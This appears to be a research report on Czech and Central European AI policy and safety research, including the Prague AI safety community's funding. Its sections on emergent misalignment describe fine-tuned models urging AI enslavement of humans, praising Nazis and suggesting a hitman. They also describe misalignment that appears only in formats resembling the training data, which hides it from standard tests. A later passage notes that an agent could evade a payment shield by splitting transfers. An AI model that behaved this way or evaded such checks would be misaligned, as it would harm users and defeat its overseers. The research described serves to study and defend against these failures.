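In 2019, an earlier Babiš government adopted the first Czech AI strategy, which academics and companies had helped to write. The foreword to Vláda ČR's *Národní strategie umělé inteligence v České republice* (2019) refers to a promise to make the country one of Europe's innovation leaders within twelve years. In July 2024, Petr Fiala's government replaced this strategy with one that runs to 2030 and covers seven areas, including research, education, industry and security.

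The OECD's *Progress in Implementing the European Union Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence* names the Ministry of Industry and Trade as the main coordinator. It reports that the Czech state invested CZK 1.2 to 1.3 billion (about €50 million) a year in AI research and development from 2021 to 2023.

Babiš returned to power in late 2025 with a coalition of ANO, SPD and the Motorists. The new government's draft programme, *Návrh programového prohlášení vlády České republiky* (Vláda ČR, 2025), has eighteen chapters. None has AI in its title, but one is on science and innovation and another is on digitalisation.

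On 12 January 2026 the cabinet appointed Lukáš Kačena as its commissioner for AI. He had run prg.ai, an association that promotes AI research and talent in Prague, since April 2022, and stepped down from it on 1 February, according to *prg.ai Leadership Changes* (2026). In the slides he presented under the ministry's name, Kačena describes his job as coordinating AI policy across the government, including strategy, legislation, support for research and international cooperation. Domácí Politika's *Kačena chce úřadům dát společné nástroje pro umělou inteligenci* (2026) reported that by September he was preparing shared AI tools so that each office would not have to develop its own.

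The prime minister chairs the new Government Council for AI, with Havlíček and Kačena as his deputies. It will oversee the national strategy and prepare major decisions for the cabinet. The idea came from Vladimír Mařík, who founded an institute for AI and robotics at the Czech Technical University. Brejlová names him and several other members in *Česko má Radu pro umělou inteligenci, členy jsou Pěchouček nebo Rehák*, including the university's rector, the head of a European language-model project and the founders of two technology companies. None of those she names is from ACS. Members can take proposals straight to Kačena, ministers or the prime minister, so a seat could give a researcher far more access to them than a published paper does.

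### The campaign to delay the AI Act

During negotiations on the AI Act, the Czech government proposed postponing some of the act's obligations by two years, until companies had enough guidance. The other member states refused, according to iSTAR (2025).

Jan Kavalírek, then the government's AI commissioner, tried again on 6 June 2025 with a proposal to the Council of the EU, where national governments negotiate laws. Other countries gradually joined him, and in 2026 the European Parliament approved a delay. In *Česko v Bruselu vyjednalo odklad kritizované regulace umělé inteligence*, Sedlák credits the Czech side with much of the result. The delay covers "high-risk" systems, which the Act regulates more strictly than any others it allows. Rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and education will now apply from 2 December 2027, and rules for AI in products that already have their own EU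 safety laws, such as machinery, from 2 August 2028.

Kavalírek argued that without a delay, companies would risk fines for failing to meet requirements that nobody was ready to apply. That is a reasonable complaint about timing, and a delay doesn't remove the rules, but people who face an automated decision about a job lose a year or more of protection. Kavalírek now represents Central and Eastern European industry and research in Brussels, and works for České Radiokomunikace, a company that wants to build one of the EU's planned "gigafactories", very large computing centres for AI.

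### Who enforces the rules

The Czech Republic has been late with its own part of the work. Member states had to name their supervisory bodies by 2 August 2025, but the cabinet approved the necessary bill only on 9 November 2026, and parliament still has to pass it. Domácí Politika's *Dozor nad AI dostane ČTÚ. Unijní termín Česko minulo před rokem* (2026) sets out how the bill divides the work:

| Body | Task |
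|---|---|
| Czech Telecommunication Office (ČTÚ) | Main supervisor and contact point for the EU; imposes fines |
| Czech National Bank | Supervises AI in banks, insurers and other firms it already oversees |
| Office for Personal Data Protection | Supervises some specified areas |
| Office for Technical Standardisation, Metrology and State Testing | Vets the companies that certify AI systems |
| Czech Agency for Standardisation | Runs the regulatory sandbox |

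In the sandbox, a company can test a new AI product under official supervision before selling it. The bill also lets a supervisor first ask a company to correct a breach. The industry ministry (MPO, 2026) emphasised when it announced the bill that a company that corrects the breach faces no proceedings.

The ministry expects enforcement to cost more than CZK 207 million (a little over €8 million) from 2026 to 2028. That is about CZK 69 million a year, around a twentieth of the state's recent annual spending on AI research. ČTÚ needs at least 24 posts. It opened its AI department in September 2026 under Anna Hroudová, who used to work on the digital economy at the Confederation of Industry.

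Two disputes remained when the bill reached the cabinet. The data protection office questioned its role and said it wouldn't get enough money. The cybersecurity agency wanted to give opinions only on matters under its own laws. The second dispute matters for more capable AI, since the agency would be an obvious source of expertise on systems that can attack computer networks.

### Loss of control and tests of frontier models

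Loss of control is absent from the main recent statements of Czech AI policy, including the ODS resolution and the ministry's announcement of the council and the bill. A leaflet from ČTÚ warns of deepfakes, manipulation, misuse of data and social scoring (rating people by their behaviour). Kačena's presentation mentions security, but alongside technological independence and Europe's relationship with the big American companies. It is less clear whether the two national strategies or the government's programme, which are much longer, discuss loss of control.

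No Czech state body is known to test frontier models, the most capable AI systems, for dangerous abilities. The sandbox is for companies' own products, and none of the tasks in the bill includes such tests. The agenda MPO published for its AI Committee for 1 December 2026 included jobs, schools, subsidies and the gigafactory, but not testing frontier models.

EU law partly explains the gap. The AI Act makes the European Commission responsible for supervising the developers of general-purpose models, and the Commission's code of practice includes loss of control among the risks these developers should assess. A scientific panel advises the Commission and can alert it to dangerous models. The panel's recent work was on the committee's agenda, so Czech officials do follow the subject indirectly. But the Czech government still has to decide how far its ministries should rely on these models.

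## What Poland, Austria, Slovakia and Hungary contribute

Research elsewhere in Central Europe could help a Czech ministry judge how far it can rely on an AI model. A researcher at a Warsaw university helped discover that teaching a model one bad habit can make it misbehave in general. Groups in Graz and near Vienna work on mathematical guarantees that a machine will stay out of dangerous situations. Most of the research comes from universities and institutes like these, and from individuals who often work with organisations abroad. Poland and Hungary also have AI safety groups, but these mainly teach, give career advice and bring people together.

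### Emergent misalignment

Developers often fine-tune a finished model, which means training it further on a small set of examples so that it does a particular job better. They expect the rest of its behaviour to stay much the same. In emergent misalignment, training a model on a narrow bad task makes it behave badly on unrelated tasks too.

*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment that revealed the effect. The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks in which a user asked for help and the assistant replied with insecure code, without mentioning the flaw. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as expected, but it also gave alarming answers to ordinary questions. It said that AIs should enslave humans, praised Nazi ideology, and suggested hiring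 a hitman to a user who had had enough of their husband.

To measure this, the team repeatedly asked the model eight open questions. A second model scored how harmful each answer was, and the team discarded answers that made no sense. The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models. These rates depend heavily on the questions. Nadaf (2026) points out in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that the fine-tuned GPT-4o's rate was only 6% on a broader set of 48 questions that the team had fixed in advance.

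Three control experiments helped to narrow down the cause:

- **Secure code:** Models trained in nearly the same way on code without security holes did not become broadly misaligned, so programming exercises alone don't cause the effect.
- **Requested insecure code:** Nor did models trained on the same insecure code when the user had explicitly asked for it, for example for teaching. The code itself therefore didn't seem to be the cause.
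- **Harmful requests:** Models trained to obey harmful requests did obey them, but they didn't misbehave broadly. The insecure-code models usually still refused such requests, so they hadn't simply lost their safety training.

Betley and colleagues concluded that the assistant's apparent intent probably matters more than the content of its answers. They also produced the effect without using code. They told a model to be "evil and misaligned" while it continued number sequences, removed that instruction from the data, and trained GPT-4o on the resulting 14,927 sequences. The sequences often included numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911. The trained model misbehaved too, especially when questions had the same format as the training examples. The effect also appeared in a model that had never been trained as a helpful assistant, so that training can't be the only cause.

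The first results came out in February 2025, and *Nature* published the extended study in January 2026. The study credits the initial finding to Anna Sztyber-Betley of Warsaw University of Technology and Jan Betley of Truthful AI, a research organisation in Berkeley. Owain Evans, also of Truthful AI, supervised the project. Sztyber-Betley is the only one of the nine authors with a Polish affiliation, so Poland's contribution is her share of the work.

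### Why the bad behaviour spreads

Researchers explain this in two main ways. According to one, a model treats its training examples as evidence about who is speaking. Someone who secretly puts security holes in other people's code is probably untrustworthy in other ways, so the model moves towards a malicious character it learned from its training text. This fits Kulveit's distinction between a chatbot's character and the machinery that produces it. According to the other, the breadth is a side effect of training, because the changes that help a model write insecure code also affect parts of it that govern other behaviour.

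Several results support the idea of a malicious character. Betley and colleagues cite a 2025 study that found a "toxic persona" pattern in a model's internal activity. Training on insecure code strengthened the pattern, which then became active when the model answered unrelated questions.

Nadaf, an independent researcher, looked for such a pattern before any bad training. He had a 14-billion-parameter model read the same text twice, once attributed to a reckless speaker and once to a careful one. The difference in the model's internal activity was similar across four unrelated subjects. When he blocked this pattern during training on bad examples, the rate of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while blocking a random pattern of the same size changed nothing. Adding the pattern to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

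This is good evidence that training uses something already in the model, but it comes from only one model, and the block also stopped that model from learning the narrow bad task. Nadaf's other experiments complicate the explanation based on intent. Models he trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5% to 8% for models trained on the same code presented as teaching material. The teaching version had seemed harmless in the original experiment.

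In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) tried to find out where the malicious characters come from. They traced the relevant internal features to web pages about villains, domination and harmful agents. Training models on those pages didn't reliably make them misaligned, but training them on synthetic questions and answers with the same content did. Perhaps a model has to be trained to give a villain's answers rather than only on text about villains.

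Other work suggests that emergent misalignment is less mysterious than its name implies. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's internal response to a test question before fine-tuning helps predict how well aligned its answer will be afterwards. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) examines whether the model already represents the narrow examples and the broad behaviour as similar before fine-tuning, in which case nothing new would have to emerge.

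*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also casts doubt on how stable the effect is. It reports that a few good examples at first seemed to repair a misaligned model almost at once, but that differences in answer length explained most of the repair. After correction for length, the models could switch repeatedly between good and bad behaviour.

No explanation is settled yet. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) point out that each one rests on different models, data and training methods, so nobody can compare them fairly. Their benchmark uses one procedure for eight models and thirteen sets of training data, with 3,202 test items on eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and discrimination. Two models could misbehave at almost the same overall rate but in very different ways. On present evidence, the most promising explanation is a character that the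 model already contains, but researchers still need to test it on many models under equal conditions.

### Repairs that hide the problem

A later study, *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), had a larger Polish contribution and matters more for anyone who has to approve a model. It tested three ways to prevent or repair emergent misalignment. Jan Dubiński, the first author, works at Warsaw University of Technology and at NASK, a Polish national research institute, and Sztyber-Betley is another of the five authors.

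One method is to mix the bad examples with good ones, and another is to train the model on good examples afterwards. The third, inoculation prompting, adds a statement to the bad examples saying that the behaviour is acceptable, for instance that cheating is allowed in this exercise. This makes the model less likely to take on a bad character. Anthropic has used inoculation prompting to train its own models.

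All three methods worked on the standard questions. The team then changed the questions to resemble the bad examples. In one test, a fifth of the training data was fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest was harmless recipes without fish. The resulting model never gave a misaligned answer to a user who was bored on a road trip, but did so 8.7% of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

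The results were stronger when the team mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. The only difference between the last two columns is an instruction to write the answer as a piece of code:

| Model | Insecure code in the training data | Misaligned answers, ordinary format | Misaligned answers, code format |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | under 0.4% | 25.0% |
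| GPT-4.1 | 20% | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | under 2.1% | 43.3% |

A small share of good data therefore made the problem almost disappear from the standard test. Training on 10,000 good conversations afterwards didn't fully remove it either. With inoculation prompting, sentences that resembled the added statement could trigger the bad behaviour, even if they meant the opposite. The problem shrank but didn't go away when the model trained on its own answers or on examples that included reasoning.

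The study also corrects the original experiment. GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code presented as teaching material had seemed safe, but they gave misaligned answers when a question mentioned an educational purpose. The teaching context had limited when the models misbehaved but had not prevented it.

The experiments are small and artificial, and both models are well behind today's best. Dubiński and colleagues still consider the repairs useful, because they reduce bad behaviour overall. But a buyer who tests a model only with general questions could approve it and later find that it misbehaves when it handles one kind of form.

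### Explaining and auditing models in Warsaw

Przemysław Biecek studies how to find such weaknesses before a model goes into use. He is a professor at the University of Warsaw and directs the Centre for Credible AI, which Warsaw University of Technology opened on 1 June 2025 to make AI systems more transparent, controllable and verifiable. ELLIIT's *Focus Period halmstad University 2026* describes his field as "Model Science".

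The paper *Model Science* (2025) compares this work to what statisticians do before they build a model, when they plot the data and look for errors and odd patterns. It proposes examining trained models in the same way as a normal part of development, mainly to find out what a model has learned and where it fails rather than to justify single predictions. For example, AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, can give wrong predictions with high confidence for proteins that have no known evolutionary relatives. A user who looked only at the confidence would trust those predictions.

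NASK, a Polish national institute, does similar work outside the universities. Szymon Łukasik, also a professor in Kraków, directs its AI Safety Research Center, according to Property Forum. In August 2026, NASK (2026) announced a grant of PLN 1,174,946 (roughly €275,000) for Sebastian Cygert, who heads its AI safety and transparency team, to develop more reliable ways of evaluating the safety of AI models. Much of the work by NASK's AI safety staff concerns responsible AI in a broad sense, not loss of control.

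### AI Safety Poland

By 2023, EA Poland ran two online AI safety groups, one technical and one on governance (EA Poland, 2023). In 2025, Marcel Windys and Jakub Nowak, two members of the Polish effective altruism community, started AI Safety Poland, a national group for people worried about advanced AI. It began with an online workspace, and EA Poland became its fiscal sponsor.

The group has grown quickly. AI Safety Poland (2026) reports that its four main meetups in the first three months of 2026 drew about 330 people. About 160 attended the one in Wrocław, mostly students, researchers and people from the IT industry. In Warsaw, more than 90 people had shown interest, but the venue had space for only about 35. The group also runs online talks, a reading club and career advice.

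Its organisers were unpaid volunteers, and a $4,800 grant was meant to cover most of the cost of five meetups. AFFINE planned to spend more than that per participant on its month at Hostačov.

The organisers describe Poland as a "European country that's not a globally important player". They want to find talented people, convince them that AI risk is serious and neglected, and help them enter the field, mostly through existing programmes abroad. Some of the people involved have taken a similar route. Jakub Kryś works for SaferAI in London, Patryk Wielopolski is a research manager at MATS, and Mateusz Bagiński's seminar took place in the Czech countryside.

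AI Safety Poland, which by then had its own foundation, invited almost 250 people to *Warsaw AI Safety Day 2026*, a one-day event on 24 October. It is unclear whether the event took place as planned or how many people came.

Poland contributes mostly through universities and individuals, though AI Safety Poland is a partial exception. The group gives researchers an audience and may help to produce new ones, but the universities, institutes and companies that employ its speakers run the research. Its plans for 2026 included helping one or two universities to offer courses on AI safety, which would bring the group and the universities closer together.

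### Shields from Graz

Austria's main contribution is in formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for proving that a system obeys a precisely written rule. Engineers have long used them on computer chips and critical software. They are harder to apply to a machine that learns by trial and error, because the machine may have to take a dangerous action to learn that the action is dangerous.

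*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, by Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, introduced the shield, a separate component that checks each action a learning system chooses and replaces it if it is too risky. Two of the six researchers, Roderick Bloem and Bettina Könighofer, worked at Graz University of Technology, and the others worked at universities in Texas and Bremen. Graz has since become a centre for research on shielding.

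*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) explains the idea with a delivery drone flying between buildings in the wind. In a simplified version, the drone flies along a street with a building on its right. Lane 1 is next to the building and lane 2 is one step further away. With each move, the drone can fly straight on or shift one lane away from the building or closer to it. There is a 10% chance that the wind also pushes it one lane towards the building.

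The written rule is that the drone must not hit the building, and the shield accepts a risk of at most 5%. It calculates the risk of an action by adding up, over everything that could happen next:

probability of that next position × lowest risk the drone can achieve from there

In lane 1, the drone can always avoid a crash by moving away, because even a gust would only keep it where it is. The lowest achievable risk there is zero. A crash counts as a risk of 1. This gives:

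| Position and chosen action | Without a gust (90%) | With a gust (10%) | Risk | What the shield does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane 1, straight on | Lane 1 | Crash | 10% | Replaces it with "move away" |
| Lane 1, move away | Lane 2 | Lane 1 | 0% | Allows it |
| Lane 2, straight on | Lane 2 | Lane 1 | 0% | Allows it |
| Lane 2, move closer | Lane 1 | Crash | 10% | Replaces it with "straight on" |

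The shield doesn't require information about where the drone is going or how it learned to fly. It doesn't change safe actions, so it has no effect on a drone that never chooses a risky one. Another version gives the drone a list of safe actions to choose from.

A limit on the risk of each move can still let the total risk build up. With a limit of 10%, the shield would let the drone fly straight on in lane 1, on the assumption that it would avoid further risk afterwards. But the drone could make the same choice again, and after four such moves the chance of a crash would be 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%. Könighofer and colleagues discuss a similar case and describe a stricter shield that takes earlier risks into account.

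For an absolute guarantee against crashes, engineers can model the wind as an opponent that always tries to crash the drone. The computer works backwards from the crash positions, marking every position from which the opponent could force a crash. The shield then keeps the drone out of all of them. This can be too cautious, since some opponents could force a crash from almost anywhere.

Both kinds of guarantee hold only if the model of the world is right. If the real wind sometimes pushes the drone two lanes, flying straight on in lane 2 can end in a crash, but the shield will count the risk as zero. Real applications may also need models with far more possible states than the billions that current shields can handle.

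Few people who build learning systems use shields so far. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, blame the lack of convenient software and the effort of writing a model of the environment. Their tool, TempestPy, connects shields to the training software researchers already use. It can write the model automatically for a family of small grid worlds, but someone still has to write it for other environments.

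*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tries to avoid this by estimating the model from the system's experience and updating the shield as the system learns. But the shield can't reliably evaluate an unfamiliar action until the system has tried it, so a cautious shield may never get the data it needs.

### Certificates that bound the risk

Researchers at the Institute of Science and Technology Austria (ISTA), near Vienna, have worked on a way to prove in advance that a finished controller is safe enough. A certificate is a function that gives every state of the system a number, roughly a danger score, and meets three conditions:

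1. The score is never negative.
2. It is at least 1 in every unsafe state.
3. From any other state, the average score after the next step is no higher than the score now.

If all three hold, the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most the starting score. This is because the average score can't rise above its starting value, and the score reaches at least 1 in every run that crashes. If the score starts at 0.02, at most 2% of runs can crash. Mathematicians call a quantity that doesn't rise on average a supermartingale.

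Suppose that a second drone flies over open ground with a wall on one side. Under its controller, each move takes it one lane further from the wall with a probability of 90% and one lane closer with a probability of 10%. A suitable score for lane k is (1/9)ᵏ, which equals 1 at the wall. In lane 2 the score is 1/81. After the next move, its average is

0.9 × 1/729 + 0.1 × 1/9 = 1/81

so it hasn't risen, and the same calculation works in every other lane. A drone that starts in lane 2 therefore has at most a 1.2% chance of ever hitting the wall, however long it flies. If it starts in lane 1, the limit is 11%.

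For a complicated controller, nobody can guess such a formula. In 2023, Krishnendu Chatterjee and Thomas Henzinger of ISTA, with Mathias Lechner and Đorđe Žikelić, published a framework in which a neural network learns the formula. One program trains the network, and another checks whether the conditions hold everywhere. If the checker finds a state where they fail, the network trains on that state and the process repeats. A faulty network can't produce a false guarantee, because every result must pass the check. But if the process never succeeds, the controller may be dangerous, or the network may have failed to find a valid formula.

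More recent work covers a wider range of rules and makes checking more practical. *Supermartingale Certificates for Quantitative Omega-regular Verification and Control* (2025), which cites the 2023 framework, deals with rules about behaviour that continues forever, such as repeatedly returning to a charging station. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) covers checking a certificate while the system is running. It cites papers from a September 2025 conference in Graz. Henzinger contributed to that conference and Könighofer co-edited its proceedings, so the two Austrian groups know each other's work.

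Certificates have the same basic limit as shields, because the second condition requires a list of unsafe states and the average in the third depends on a model of what happens next. If the drone moves towards the wall 20% of the time instead of the modelled 10%, its true chance of hitting the wall from lane 2 is 6.3%, five times the certificate's bound.

### Slovakia and Hungary

Slovakia's best-known institution in this area is the Kempelen Institute of Intelligent Technologies, an independent non-profit in Bratislava. Its researchers study disinformation and trustworthy AI, among other subjects, and have tested how readily language models write false news articles. This work addresses present harms, and it is unclear whether Slovakia also has an organised group concerned with existential risk.

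Hungary has such a group. *The hasty start of Budapest AI Safety* describes an early retreat where the most experienced local contributors had studied AI safety for six to twelve months and had never done research in it. Most participants had only just finished an introductory course, so the organiser thought this was enough experience and that flying in an expert would probably not have been worth it.

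In early 2024 the group opened its courses to the whole country and became AI Safety Hungary. According to its post *Growing together*, its mailing list grew from about 140 to about 530 contacts after October 2023, and it was helping to create an online version of ARENA, a technical course for future alignment researchers. In *AIS Hungary is hiring a part-time Technical Lead* (2024), the group said its purpose was to build technical and governance talent through courses, career advice and personal contacts. It also advertised for an operations lead to work 15 to 30 hours a week alongside its director, Milán Alexy. The group teaches people who may later do research, and doesn't present itself as a research organisation.

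Its founder, Gergő Gáspár, has since become a co-director of the European Network for AI Safety, so some of Hungary's influence comes through people who organise for a wider region. Mihály Barasz, the early ACS collaborator, may well belong in an account of Hungarians abroad, but his work is weak evidence of what Hungary contributes. His PAIR biography mentions a consulting company in Zurich and no Hungarian institution.

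### Provable reliability and existential risk

The researchers in Graz and at ISTA call a system safe if it provably obeys a stated rule in a stated environment, perhaps with a small probability of failure. Most people at an AI Safety Poland meetup mean something different by safety, since people concerned with existential risk worry about general systems that can act in almost any environment and for which nobody has managed to write down all the rules.

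Emergent misalignment shows why a proof is hard to get for such systems. Before the experiment, nobody would have thought to write a rule against a programming assistant recommending a hitman. A long list of similar rules would still miss most of what a language model could say. Researchers also lack a reliable model of how a conversation changes what a user believes and does. A shield would be even less able to prevent gradual disempowerment, because it could happen even if every AI obeyed its written rules.

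A good argument for the formal approach is that a shield works whether the system behind it is well-meaning, malicious or badly trained, and its designers can state exactly what they have proved and assumed. Tests of language models offer nothing comparable. One model's rate of emergent misalignment was 20% on one set of questions and 6% on another, and a repaired model passed the standard test but failed when it had to answer in code.

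The two communities do talk to each other. Könighofer and Rüdiger Ehlers, two of the inventors of shielding, discussed it on the *Technical AI Safety* podcast, according to TU Graz's *Podcast*. The most promising common ground is AI agents that act through other software, because many of their actions are easy to define even if their reasons are not. A company could put a shield between an AI agent and its bank account, with a rule that a person must approve any payment above €500. This rule would hold even if the agent had picked up a malicious character from its training. But the agent could still move €2,000 in five payments of €400 unless the shield also limited the total.

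## Why Prague and not Warsaw, Vienna or Budapest

Prague is the only one of the four capitals known to have had a research group concerned with existential risk, a house for visitors and a long-running international summer school. Universities and institutes in and around Warsaw and Vienna do serious work on safe AI, and Budapest has a group that trains newcomers.

The several plausible explanations for Prague's success are better tested by what they predict about Warsaw, Vienna and Budapest than by how well they fit Prague. Most of them fit Prague well, but anyone who starts from a success can find many things that came before it.

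| City | Resident organisations | Recurring international events | Dedicated space | Known grants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prague | ACS, Epistea | Human-Aligned AI Summer School, first held in 2018 | Fixed Point in 2022 and 2023; later status unknown | Up to $1.44 million for ACS; about $4.5 million for a chateau outside the city |
| Warsaw | Centre for Credible AI, NASK's safety team, AI Safety Poland (national) | Unknown | Unknown | $4,800 for AI Safety Poland's meetups; about €275,000 for research at NASK |
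| Vienna | ISTA, outside the city | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Budapest | AI Safety Hungary (national) | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

Where this report marks something as "unknown", it may still exist. Prague's organisers wrote long posts in English to attract visitors and donors, so they are easier to find out about than a group that never needed either. Prague also looks less exceptional if the comparison includes Berlin. In 2022 the organisers described Prague's effective altruism community as at least comparable to any other in continental Europe, with about 20 full-time people. Someone from Berlin replied that a quick count there came to more than 30.

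### A few founders who came home

Perhaps Prague has a cluster because a few unusually capable people wanted to live there. Kulveit had worked in Oxford and Gavenčiak in Zurich. Kulveit was then involved in ACS, Epistea and the summer school. If he and Gavenčiak had settled in Vienna, the research group might well be there now. No one in the cluster seems to have argued for this explanation in public, though it would be awkward for the founders to do so.

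The founder explanation predicts that people from the other countries who could have founded something similar went elsewhere, and several did. Jakub Kryś works in London, Mateusz Bagiński organised his seminar in the Czech countryside, and Mihály Barasz was one of the first people to work with ACS. But Anna Sztyber-Betley works in Warsaw and helped discover emergent misalignment, and no comparable cluster has formed around her. The explanation could still hold if a city needs a founder who wants to build institutions as well as do research. That is a reasonable condition, but it makes the explanation hard to refute, because any city without a cluster can be said to lack such a person.

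The Czech community also predates ACS. It had shared rooms in the Dharmasala teahouse from 2016 and hosted its first summer school in 2018, four years before ACS began. Returning founders therefore explain the research group better than they explain the community that was there to support it.

### Foreign money

One explanation for Prague's lead is that it had a team ready to apply for funding in 2022, when donors had unusually large sums to spend on reducing existential risk.

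The best-documented supporter of ACS is the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which organises grant rounds mainly for Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped create Skype. Several evaluators estimate how much good each applicant would do with each additional dollar, and software turns their estimates into recommended grants. The method favours a project that one evaluator is excited about over one that everyone mildly likes.

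The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2022) recommended $425,000 for ACS in the first half of 2022, around the time the group launched. The fund's *SFF-2022-H2 S-Process Recommendations* (2022) lists neither ACS nor Epistea. The later figures in the table come from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) and from the fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) and *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025).

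| Round | Recommended for ACS | Recommended for others, with Epistea receiving the money |
|---|---|---|
| 2022, first half | $425,000 | None listed |
| 2022, second half | None listed | None listed |
| 2023, second half | $243,500 | Epistea itself $229,000; PIBBSS $186,000 |
| 2024 | $64,000 | AI Futures Project $505,000; Sentinel $131,000; Simplex $74,000 |
| 2025 | $706,000 | Live Theory $128,000; Amplifying AI Safety $30,000 |

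The total for ACS is $1,438,500, including a $306,000 matching pledge that the group would receive only if other donors also gave. These amounts are recommendations, and the fund warns that some may never become grants. The 2023 figure includes $231,500 from Lightspeed Grants, a separate process that Tallinn also funded.

ACS's support varied a great deal from round to round. The $64,000 recommended in 2024 was less than the lowest salary the group advertised a year later, so it must have had savings or other donors. The next recommendation, made in 2025 after *Gradual Disempowerment* came out, was $706,000, eleven times as large. The paper may have helped, but so may the choice of evaluators, who worked in three panels. The three members of the "Freedom" panel accounted for $689,000 of the total, and the six members of the main panel for $17,000.

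One of those three was Zvi Mowshowitz, who has written about gradual disempowerment at length, though the fund doesn't publish how each person judged ACS. Deger Turan, a co-author of the paper, sat on the main panel in 2024, which recommended nothing for the group. The researchers and the people who assess them belong to a small network, but being part of it doesn't guarantee funding.

### The FTX grant and its aftermath

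The largest known grant came in July 2022, when the FTX Foundation, the charity of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, gave about $4.5 million to the European Summer Program on Rationality (ESPR), a Czech educational non-profit. Roughly $3.5 million of it went towards the chateau at Hostačov, according to a *Forbes* report quoted by the blog Balloon Juice. Irena Kotíková had applied for the grant to set up an international education centre. That summer, the organisers of the Prague Fall Season promised events at a new permanent venue about 75 minutes from the city, presumably the chateau.

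FTX collapsed in November. A forum post titled *ESPR should return the FTX-funded chateau* urged Kotíková and ESPR to give up the property. It cited Czech reporting that she was prepared to return the money if asked. She replied that she knew of no legal way to send it back that would reliably get it to FTX's customers, and that she would wait for the bankruptcy proceedings. She also said that a separate organisation owned the chateau and that it was not an effective altruism project.

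It was uncertain whether the bankruptcy covered the grant. In CryptoPotato's *Effective Altruism FTX-Linked Charity Org Spent $3.5 Million on Czech Castle*, Kotíková explains that the body that signed the agreement was not among the bankrupt companies, but nobody had yet established where its money came from. The agreement also required the recipients to spend the whole grant. It is unclear how the matter ended. AFFINE held its seminar at the Hostačov chateau in 2026, more than three years after the collapse.

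The programmes in Prague cut back. For 2023, Epistea could no longer promise residents a stipend or money for travel and housing, and Fixed Point introduced paid membership. That May, Epistea said in *Announcing a new organization Epistea* that it had no institutional funding.

That was accurate at the time, but the Survival and Flourishing Fund's list for the second half of 2023 includes $229,000 for Epistea's general costs, including a first instalment of $40,000. The lists for 2024 and 2025 include no grant of this kind. There seems to be no public evidence that FTX paid for the house in Prague or the first residency. Epistea described paid membership as a way to make the house sustainable.

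Other donors supported the Czech organisers. Open Philanthropy's *FABRIC General Support* records $1,436,000 over two years for FABRIC, a Czech-based organisation that runs rationality camps for talented young people. Longterm Wiki's *Organize the third Human-Aligned AI Summer School* lists $110,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund for the 2022 school. It also lists more than a dozen other grants to the Czech Association for Effective Altruism, at least one of them from January 2021.

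None of the organisations in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's five lists is plainly based in Warsaw, Vienna or Budapest, although the 2023 list includes many individuals and abbreviations with no location. This is what we would expect if money created the Prague cluster, but donors can only choose among the people who apply, so the lists would look the same if nobody in the other three cities had proposed anything similar. Prague was also not the only city where donors paid for workspace, since Open Philanthropy gave CHF 90,756 (about $101,000) for a coworking space in Zurich.

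If foreign money were the explanation, the cluster should also have faded when money became scarce. The residencies did become less generous, but ACS survived and the summer school now takes place every year. The teahouse and the first school also came before any of the grants listed here. Foreign money therefore seems to explain the size of the 2022 plans better than it explains why Prague had people to make them.

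### Rooms and people who could run events

The organisers of the first season attributed much of the Czech community's success to always having had a physical place to meet and work. They were also proud that people there were willing to do necessary jobs that bring little status. Another person familiar with the community wrote that Prague had had a coworking space since about 2017, earlier than almost anywhere else, and that the community had concentrated on its work and neglected to publicise it.

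This explanation has a plausible mechanism. A researcher in Oxford who wants to hold a workshop needs someone to arrange lodging, meals and contracts, and to help guests with travel problems. If a team in Prague has done this before, holding the workshop there is easier than training a new team in Budapest. Each event also gives the team more practice, so a small early advantage can grow.

The grant lists show that foreign projects trusted Epistea to handle their money. In 2024 the fund recommended $710,000 for three other projects through Epistea, eleven times as much as for ACS. One was the AI Futures Project, an American group that publishes forecasts about AI. But projects didn't have to work in Prague to use a Czech fiscal sponsor, so this arrangement didn't necessarily bring researchers to the city. By 2025, the AI Futures Project and PIBBSS were receiving grants through their own organisations.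 That year's list also included two AFFINE research projects, and the money for both was to go through a different sponsor, Ashgro, although AFFINE's seminar later took place at Hostačov.

If operations made the difference, the other capitals should have lacked people who could do this work. The evidence from Poland is mixed. AI Safety Poland's volunteers run well-attended meetups and have had a fiscal sponsor, so Poland has capable organisers and a way to receive grants. But it doesn't seem to have had a paid team with a house to run and years of experience with foreign guests. There is too little information to judge Vienna and Budapest.

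### Low costs, good connections and the EU

The season's organisers also advertised Prague as a cheap, pleasant city where visitors could concentrate. Lower rent lets a researcher on a fixed stipend work for more months. Citizens of many countries outside the EU can stay for three months without a visa. The organisers also said that people from Eastern Europe and Asia who struggle to get British or American visas could often get Czech ones.

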